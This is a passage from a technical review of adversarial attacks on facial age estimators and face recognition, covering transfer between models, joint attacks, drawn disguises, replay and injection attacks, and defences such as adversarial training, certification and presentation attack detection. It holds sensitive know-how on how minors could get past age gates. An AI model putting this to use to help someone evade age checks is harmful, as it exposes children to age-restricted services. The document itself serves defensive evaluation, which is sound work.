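Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, quote results for an attribute classifier that began as a network for identifying people. Its average error over 40 attributes, including "young", was 12.7%, compared with 20.0% for always choosing the more common label and 9.2% for networks trained separately on each attribute. But its developers had also fine-tuned it on attributes, so we can infer little from the result about an ordinary identity embedding.

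By Marshalkin's figures, ArcFace missed ten times as many same-person pairs on AgeDB-30 as on LFW, so its embeddings probably change somewhat as a person ages. Photos taken decades apart also differ in camera quality and hairstyle, which could explain part of the gap.

### Why shared information is a poor guide to transfer

Two models can encode different information and still depend on the same pixels. Fine texture around the eyes might help one model estimate age and another tell two people apart. Noise that changes this texture could then disturb both outputs, even if neither model's features were useful for the other's task.

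Attacks built on FaceNet transferred poorly to ArcFace-based software in the de-identification tests, even though both models identify people well.

What matters for transfer is how the two models' gradients line up. Suppose an attacker raises an age estimate f by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of the age gradient. To a first approximation, the similarity s to the photo on file changes by

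Δs ≈ ε Σᵢ sign(∂f/∂xᵢ) · (∂s/∂xᵢ) = −(2p − 1) · ε · G

G is the sum of the absolute gradients of s, and p is the fraction of G that comes from pixel values where the change that raises age also lowers similarity. At p = 0.5, the increases and decreases in similarity cancel. At p = 1, the age attack lowers similarity as much as a dodging attack of the same size.

For an invented recognition model with G = 100, a dodging attack at 2/255 would lower similarity by 0.78. An age attack at the same budget with p = 0.55 would lower it by only 0.08, and p would have to be about 0.76 to lower similarity from 0.70 to 0.30. But at 8/255, even p = 0.55 would lower similarity by 0.31. A slight alignment between the gradients might therefore go unnoticed at a small budget and break many matches at a larger one.

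Marshalkin's tests don't measure p. Measuring it would require computing both gradients on the same photos, or running images from an attack on an age estimator through a recognition model and comparing the effect with that of random noise of the same size.

### Attributes that flip together

Rozsa and colleagues provide the best evidence on accidental transfer between facial tasks. They compared 40 separate networks, one for each attribute in the CelebA dataset of celebrity photos, with a single network called MOON that predicts all 40. They altered 1,000 photos to flip the prediction for one attribute at a time and checked which other predictions changed.

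*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) introduced the fast flipping attribute (FFA) method, which pushes the chosen attribute's score towards zero, the boundary between "yes" and "no". The loss does not reward changing any other attribute, so any other flip is accidental. In one of the paper's examples, faint noise makes a network label a young person as old.

With a separate network for each attribute, most perturbations that flipped one attribute left the others unchanged. The exceptions mostly involved related traits. For example, 26% of the images altered to flip "goatee" also flipped "no beard".

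Related attributes flipped together much more often in MOON. Flipping "goatee", "moustache" or "sideburns" also flipped "no beard" in more than 70% of cases, but flipping "no beard" changed those three much less often. Flipping "young" changed "attractive" in more than half of cases. Some attributes, such as "bald" and "pale skin", never flipped when the noise targeted another attribute.

The separate networks had the same architecture and training photos, which should have made transfer easier. An age estimator and a recognition model usually differ in both, so this result suggests that accidental transfer between them would be limited. But FFA stops as soon as the chosen attribute flips, and the main tests counted only images that still looked nearly identical to the originals. An attacker who used the full budget of 8/255 might cause more side effects. The 40 attributes also did not include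 identity, and a similarity score can fall substantially without any attribute changing.

### When an edit changes identity

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily joint optimisation can be mistaken for accidental transfer. The attack uses an image generator to edit facial attributes, mainly expression and hair colour, so that recognition models match the face to a different person. It succeeded almost every time at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

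The attribute edit alone didn't cause those matches. Qiu and colleagues first let the attacker adjust only the strength of the edit, a single number. This succeeded in 0.08% to 0.31% of attempts across four recognition models. With 1,280 people in the test, those rates correspond to one to four successes, about what chance would produce at that threshold.

The successful version blended the original and edited faces inside the generator, with a separate weight for each part of the generator's internal representation. The attacker could tune thousands of these weights against the recognition model, so the image contained both a visible edit and an optimised perturbation.

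These were impersonation tests. The low rates for the edit alone show that changing someone's hair colour rarely makes them match a particular stranger. They don't show whether the person still matches their own photo, which would matter more to an attacker trying to pass an age gate and a face match with one selfie.

### One image against several models

Attacks on other parts of face recognition systems give a clearer comparison between accidental transfer and joint optimisation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make a photo match another person and also pass presentation attack detection (PAD). They started from images of prints or screens, which a PAD model should reject. All the attacks used substitute models, so the results measure transfer to unseen models.

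| Measure | Eight attacks on recognition only | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled recognition, three models | 20.9–43.8% | 55.7–61.3% |
| Fooled the PAD model IADG | 2.1–5.3% | 94.4% |
| Fooled the PAD model AMEL | 1.5–3.0% | 41.0% |
| Fooled recognition and IADG together | 0.5–1.5% | 53.2–58.7% |
| Fooled recognition and AMEL together | 0.5–1.2% | 26.8–29.1% |

Attacks aimed only at recognition hardly ever fooled both models. Even their low success rates against PAD may not reflect transfer, because the results don't include how often the PAD models accepted the same images without noise.

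The joint attack had to balance two losses on different scales. In a 2024 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the two models' gradients conflict because the tasks differ. In the 2025 tests against AMEL, adding a PAD loss raised joint success from 1.2–1.5% to about 14%, and rebalancing the two losses at each step then doubled it to 27–29%. An attack on age and identity would have the same problem, since one loss might be in years and the other in cosine similarity.

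In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) found a similar difference with a face detector and a recognition model. They optimised patterns on digital eyeglass frames with full access to both models. Patterns built against one model succeeded every time on that model but in fewer than half of cases on the other. When they optimised the patterns against both models jointly, the success rate against the whole system was 100% for four of the five people in the impersonation test and 67% for the fifth.

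That impersonation test resembles the age problem because the attacker wanted to change one decision without disrupting another. Large plain frames lowered the detector's average confidence that it had found a face to around 0.5. The optimised pattern raised it to between 0.85 and 0.95 while also making the recognition model match someone else. The test used only five people per attack and set no tight limit on pixel changes within the frames, so it shows that joint attacks are possible, but not how often they would work with faint noise or on a larger group.

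Both studies suggest that an attacker could optimise one selfie against both an age estimator and a recognition model, but they don't show how much extra noise this would take.

### One network for age and identity

A service could also use one network for both tasks, with a shared core and separate outputs for age and identity. Rozsa and colleagues' results suggest that accidental side effects would be more common in such a network. They also flipped 73.8% of correctly classified attributes in MOON with nearly invisible noise, compared with 59.7% in the separate networks. Li and colleagues cite other work finding that multi-task training makes features more robust, so a shared core isn't necessarily weaker.

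Marshalkin notes that an age estimator built on a frozen recognition network would necessarily retain identity information, but says, without giving a source, that no deployed age estimator works this way. The age classifiers that Liao attacked in 2018 began as recognition networks, though further training on age may have removed some identity information.

In the simplest shared design, the network calculates age directly from the identity embedding e:

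age = w · e + c

where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. If e has length 1, raising the age estimate by three years means moving the embedding a distance d of at least 3/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The similarity between the old and new embeddings is then at most

1 − d²/2

If ‖w‖ is 20 years per unit of distance, d is at least 0.15 and the similarity can be as high as 0.99. If ‖w‖ is 5, d is at least 0.6 and the similarity can't exceed 0.82. When the two models share an embedding, an attacker who raises the age estimate therefore also changes the embedding used for identity, but that change may be far too small to break the match.

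## Which defences carry over from face recognition to age estimation?

Most defences for face recognition could also protect an age estimator, but researchers have rarely tested them on one. Training on altered images and averaging over random noise need only small changes to suit a model that outputs an age. Software that detects photos and screens did badly in a direct test on age data, partly because the genuine images differed from its training images. The largest difference lies outside the models, because face verification ties a selfie to one person's stored photo, whereas an age gate usually admits any face that looks old enough.

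### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, a network learns from altered images that keep their correct labels. Yang and colleagues write this for recognition as two nested problems:

min over ω of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ηᵢ of L(h(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here h is the network with weights ω, yᵢ is the identity of the person in photo xᵢ, and L is the training loss. The noise ηᵢ may change each pixel value by at most ε. For the inner problem, PGD searches for the noise that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that noisy photo, and the two steps repeat.

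For an age estimator, yᵢ is an age, and L can be the error in years or the distance between the predicted and target age distributions. The operator of an age gate might prefer a one-sided loss for minors:

L = max(0, f(x + η) − y)

A one-sided loss penalises only overestimates, the errors that would help a minor pass as an adult. Used alone, it would teach the network to guess low, so the designer would have to combine it with an ordinary loss on unaltered photos.

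Yang and colleagues trained with noise of up to 8/255. The table shows the share of unaltered pairs each model classified correctly and the median noise limit, in brightness levels, at which the iterative BIM attack succeeded.

| Recognition model | Correct on clean pairs | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| ArcFace, adversarially trained | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |
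| TRADES, a related training method | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 |

Adversarial training raised ArcFace's dodging budget almost sixfold, but it also raised errors on clean pairs from 0.3% to 12.3%. The dodging budget rose only 2.5-fold when the attack limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any value.

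Changing the input reduced accuracy very little but gave less protection. Compression or blurring might reduce accuracy more for an age estimator than for a face recognition model, because the tests at different image sizes showed that age estimators depend on fine detail.

The accuracy figures understate how much adversarial training reduces genuine matches at a strict threshold. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested four adversarially trained models from the same benchmark. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, they accepted only 12.8% to 51.9% of genuine pairs. The paper's generated faces never matched when the attack used the models' own scores, but a model that rejects most genuine users will also reject most impostors. The PGD-trained ArcFace model accepted 84.2% of genuine pairs and 7.2% of impostor pairs at the threshold that gave its best accuracy, but only 38.9%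 of genuine pairs at the strict threshold.

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, report a much smaller cost for a defence against visible edits. Their attack, BoundStyle, uses an image generator to make changes such as a different pose, lighting or apparent age until a recognition model misses the match. They fine-tuned existing models on a quick version of this attack, together with pixel noise and unaltered photos. The loss compares three photos:

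L = max(0, s(n, a) − s(p, a) + μ)

Here, a is the altered photo, p is another photo of the same person, n is the most similar photo of someone else in the batch, and μ is a small margin. An age loss needs only one photo.

On the LFW dataset, the defence raised the share of altered pairs that a ResNet model matched from 70.8% to 84.3% at a medium perturbation budget and from 39.5% to 50.7% at the largest. Accuracy on clean pairs didn't fall at a threshold that allowed one false match in 100, but it might at a stricter threshold of one in 1,000. On the VGG-Face dataset, the gain at the largest budget was only 0.7 percentage points. People also found it much harder to match faces altered that much, so the model may have missed some matches because the person really did look different.

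The defence helped much more when the attacker did not know about it. Against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training, an undefended RepVGG model matched 38.0% of altered LFW pairs at the largest budget. The defended version matched 88.9% when the attacker had optimised against the undefended model, but only 50.0% when the attacker had optimised against the defended one. Tests of age estimators should therefore include an attacker who knows about the defence.

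This method only partly carries over to age estimation. A recognition model should ignore signs of ageing, because an older face still belongs to the same person, but an age estimator relies on them. An estimator trained to label every artificially aged 15-year-old as 15 might also underestimate the ages of real adults. Changes in pose and lighting don't create this conflict, and drawn beards create it only in part.

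Liao's 2018 work on age-group classifiers proposed a form of adversarial training in which two networks learn from each other's altered images. Its age groups are too broad to show how much accuracy such training would lose at an age gate of 18. For face recognition, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* attributes the drop in accuracy on unaltered images to distortions in the embedding space and notes that newer training methods reduce this drop.

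### Certified robustness

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but doesn't rule out a better attack. A certificate is a proof that rules one out within limits. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 review of networks designed to come with such proofs, defines a certificate as a radius around an input within which no perturbation can change the decision. The review also points out that a model can be hard to fool without having a certificate, or have certificates that cover only tiny changes.

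Randomised smoothing provides certificates by running a model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and combining the answers. For a classifier, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the radius as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

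A regression model can report its average output over noisy copies of the input, which requires no retraining according to *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026). *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a version that reports the median. The median would often suit an age gate better. If the model estimates 15 for 90% of the noisy copies and 70 for the other 10%, the average is 20.5 but the median is 15.

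A gate has only two outcomes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of noisy copies whose estimate falls below the threshold. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. That sounds large, but R limits the length of the whole perturbation. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour crop, it allows a change of only about 0.33/255 per value.

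*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certified the robustness of MiVOLO-v2, a current age estimator, on 100 test points. Its best method reached a mean certified radius of 2.152, compared with 0.817 for an earlier method. The images were only 64 × 64 pixels, so a perturbation of length 2.152 could change every value by about 5/255, roughly the level at which the white-box attacks by Liao and Matak ruined age estimates.

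This defence probably makes age estimates much less accurate. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, or about 191 of the 255 brightness levels, and in tests by Paplhám and Franc, shrinking images to 64 × 64 more than doubled another age estimator's average error. The mean radius also doesn't show how many minors' estimates provably stay below 18, and it is too small to cover most disguises. For example, a drawn moustache that changes 1% of the values in a 64 × 64 image by 100 levels amounts to a change of length 4.3 or so, twice the mean radius.

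Certifying a recognition model is harder in one respect, because it must compare people who never appeared in training. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, use a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the image. The same idea is simple to apply to age. If a perturbation of length r can't move the estimate by more than K·r years, then an estimate below the threshold is safe within

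R = (τ − f(x)) / K

For an estimate of 15, a threshold of 18 and a K of 10, R is 0.3.

Paik and colleagues found that such a training method gave typical recognition systems very small guaranteed limits, and they proposed an alternative. In the 2025 tests, their model accepted 84.0% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, far more than the adversarially trained models. It also matched the wrong person in 76% to 91% of attempts with generated faces. The certificate offers no protection against these attempts, because a newly generated face isn't a small change to an existing photo.

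Smoothing can also certify robustness to visible edits if the random noise is added to an image generator's settings instead of the pixels. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* tested this on three recognition models. The method certified very few photos against all the edits small enough to preserve identity.

### Retraining only the last step

Sarridis and colleagues tested a less computationally demanding defence against the drawn marks described earlier. They kept each of their seven networks unchanged and trained a small two-layer classifier on its internal features to separate underage from old-enough faces. The training photos came from the FairFace dataset and included photos of minors with stubble, moustaches, lipstick or eye makeup drawn on. These altered photos made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the underage samples. Sarridis and colleagues don't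 give the number of images.

One study compared ordinary training with four methods for reducing a network's reliance on misleading cues. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing labelled group. LfF trains a deliberately biased model and, when training the main model, gives more weight to the photos the biased one gets wrong. FLAC reduces the statistical link between the misleading cue and the learned features. BPA groups photos by their features and reweights the groups, without needing labels for the cue.

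The table shows the share of minors that each system still refused under the mark that fooled it most. The altered share was 1%.

| Network | Original output | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 88.4% | 84.7% | 95.6% |
| MiVOLO | 29.8% | 59.2% | 93.0% |
| ViT-Age | 73.0% | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 61.6% | 87.2% | 93.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 64.6% | 78.0% | 89.2% |
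| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9% | 85.8% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97.5% | 89.2% | 95.4% |

At this share, BPA was the best of the five methods for every network. It cut MiVOLO's flip rate under stubble from 34.3% with ordinary training to 3.7%. The choice of method mattered less with more altered photos. When 10% of the photos were altered, BPA was best for four of the seven networks, and ordinary training beat it on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6.

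Part of the improvement came from replacing an age estimate with a classifier trained for this one decision. That change accounts for 29.4 of the 63.2 points MiVOLO gained. LLaVA-1.6, already the most robust model, did slightly worse with the new classifier than without it.

These gains are hard to judge because the results don't include how many people who were old enough the new classifiers refused. A classifier that refused everyone would score 100% in the table. The tests also used the same four drawing routines as the training, so they don't show whether the classifiers would resist grey hair, a photorealistic beard or anything else not used in training. All the test children were under 10, and 12-year-olds would be a harder case.

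This method learns from a fixed set of marks, whereas adversarial training generates a new worst case at every step. The method is still the most practical defence here for an operator who can't retrain a large model, provided someone checks its effect on genuine adults.

### Detecting photos and screens

In principle, the same presentation attack detection (PAD) software could protect both face recognition and age estimation. Korshunov, George and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, tested this with 3,504 photos from the UTKFace dataset. They sharpened the photos with restoration software, displayed them on an iPad and filmed the screen with three phones.

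The replays hardly affected the age estimators. The estimators sorted faces into seven age categories, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.567 to 0.599 on the originals and 0.510 to 0.597 on the replays. The systems therefore usually still classify a replayed adult as an adult. But the classifications were unreliable even on the originals, where one of the better systems placed 80% of photos of 13-to-18-year-olds in adult categories.

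Two presentation attack detection (PAD) systems trained on a standard set of attacks on face recognition did much worse on the age-estimation data. The table gives their combined error at the detection threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal on the standard data.

| PAD system | Standard benchmark | iPhone replays | Galaxy replays | Huawei replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
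| DeepPixBiS | 2.1% | 38.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| CDCN++ | 7.5% | 45.4% | 52.9% | 61.2% |

The combined error is the average of two rates:

combined error = (attacks accepted + genuine images rejected) / 2

Korshunov and colleagues don't report the two rates separately, but the combined figures limit each one. For DeepPixBiS on the Huawei replays, the rates add up to 115.4%. Neither can exceed 100%, so the system must have rejected at least 15.4% of the genuine images. On the iPhone replays, the rates add up to 77.8%. The genuine images and the threshold were the same for all three phones, so the system rejected at most 77.8% of the genuine images. By the same reasoning, it rejected at most 4.2% on the standard benchmark.

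Unfamiliar genuine images therefore account for 7.7 to 38.9 percentage points of the combined error on each phone. The attacks account for the rest, including the whole difference between phones. DeepPixBiS accepted Huawei replays 37.6 percentage points more often than iPhone replays.

The Huawei replays passed as genuine more often than the genuine images did, by 15.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that UTKFace consists of photos from the internet, many at low resolution, while the replayed copies had gone through the restoration software. The PAD training data also contained almost no children. In a real app, a genuine image would be a fresh selfie, which might look more like the detectors' training images. The experiment shows that good results on a recognition benchmark don't guarantee protection for an age gate, but the error rates for live selfies could be considerably lower.

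PAD also can't stop every attack. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's image with a prepared file, so there may be no screen edge or print texture to detect. Optimised noise is most likely to arrive this way, since filming a screen or print would distort it. The defence is to check that the image came directly from the camera, but Korshunov and colleagues didn't test this check. Neither PAD nor this check would detect drawn stubble, because the face is live and the camera image is genuine.

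Detectors for altered pixels could help with injected files, and the best entry in the 2025 recognition challenge missed very few. But according to the 2026 survey, such detectors tend to overfit to particular attacks. Shapira and colleagues add that many edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, so a service that refused every edited image would turn away many legitimate users.

Averaging a detector's results over all attack types can hide such weaknesses, even a total failure on one kind of replay. For their benchmark, Korshunov and colleagues instead followed an ISO standard and counted the attack type that each detector handled worst. In May 2024, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, launched a certification programme for remote identity checks that use the face (ID Tech Wire, *FIDO Launches Certification Program for Face-based Remote IDV*, 2024). The two detectors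 did so badly on age data that a certificate for identity checks would be weak evidence that the same software can protect an age gate. An operator would want test results for children and for the phones its users own.

### Whose face is it?

An age gate usually has no stored photo to match, so an attacker can show it any photo of an older person from the internet, as Korshunov and colleagues point out, or use an ageing filter that changes the face beyond recognition. Presentation attack detection (PAD) therefore matters even more for an age gate than for face verification.

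A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by requesting a turn of the head. This makes a still photo much less useful, but a child could still have an older brother take the check. Neither a liveness check nor a perfectly robust age estimator would detect that he isn't the person who will use the account.

A service can close this gap by linking the age check to an identity. It could match the selfie to a document with a date of birth, or store an embedding from the age check and compare it with the user's face later. The user then has to pass a face recognition check, which has all the weaknesses described earlier and will sometimes reject genuine users.

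This link also reduces privacy. A service that only estimates age can delete the selfie as soon as it has an estimate, and it never needs to know who the person is. A stored embedding can identify the person again, and a document usually reveals a name as well as an age. A service could limit the loss of privacy by comparing faces only within one session and then deleting the embedding, but the user could still hand the account to someone else the next day.

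Limiting what an attacker learns from each attempt carries over easily. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* suggests returning only a decision from a recognition service, or adding noise to the score, though it warns that hiding scores may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. An age gate can return "pass" or "fail" without showing the estimate. This doesn't stop attacks that need only the decision, such as Matak's boundary attack, but those take thousands of attempts, which a service can limit.

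Sarridis and colleagues note that platforms may also use account activity and network signals. These signals could catch a child whose selfie passes the age check, but nobody has shown how often they do, and using them requires the platform to monitor more of what its users do.

### Setting the pass mark above the age limit

An operator can also set the pass mark above the legal age limit. Suppose the limit is 18 and the pass mark is 25. If a disguise raises a teenager's estimate from 15 to 22.7, he still can't get in without a second check. That shift of 7.7 years is the average that Shen and colleagues measured for a beard, makeup, wrinkles and grey hair together.

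Individual estimates can shift far more than the average. In the same study, a beard alone raised one child's estimate by 20 years. The shift also depends on the model. The drawn stubble used by Sarridis and colleagues raised estimates by 2.9 years on average, but by 6.8 to 8.6 years on MiVOLO. A margin based on the overall average would therefore leave a MiVOLO-based age gate poorly protected.

The next table shows the trade-off in a hypothetical model. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five years, which makes it about as accurate as the best models in the tests by Ren and colleagues. The disguise adds 7.7 years to every estimate.

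| Person | Passes at 18 | Passes at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | 27% | 2% |
| Aged 15, disguised | 83% | 32% |
| Aged 20 | 66% | 16% |
| Aged 25 | 92% | 50% |
| Aged 30 | 99% | 84% |

The higher pass mark stops most disguised 15-year-olds, but nearly a third still get through because the model had already overestimated their age. At that pass mark, 84% of 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds need a second check.

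The margin helps less against optimised noise. By the earlier approximation, ε ≈ m/G, moving an estimate from 15 to 25 takes 3.3 times the budget needed to move it to 18. In the invented example with G = 1,000, the required budget rises from 0.77/255 to 2.55/255, which is still well within the budgets researchers commonly allow.

Recognition systems can similarly use a stricter match threshold. Raising the threshold on an existing model rejects many genuine users, so *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* trained a prototype from scratch for a higher one. At least 97% of generated faces matched on two ordinary models, compared with between 3% and 16% on the prototype. However, a stricter match threshold makes dodging easier. A higher pass mark doesn't have this drawback for an age gate that only needs to keep minors out.

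The second check should rely on different evidence from the first. A second selfie sent to the same age estimator adds little, because the same drawn beard will probably fool it again. An identity document avoids that problem, but most of the people who have to show one will be young adults who were entitled to enter, so most of the privacy lost in keeping minors out will be theirs.
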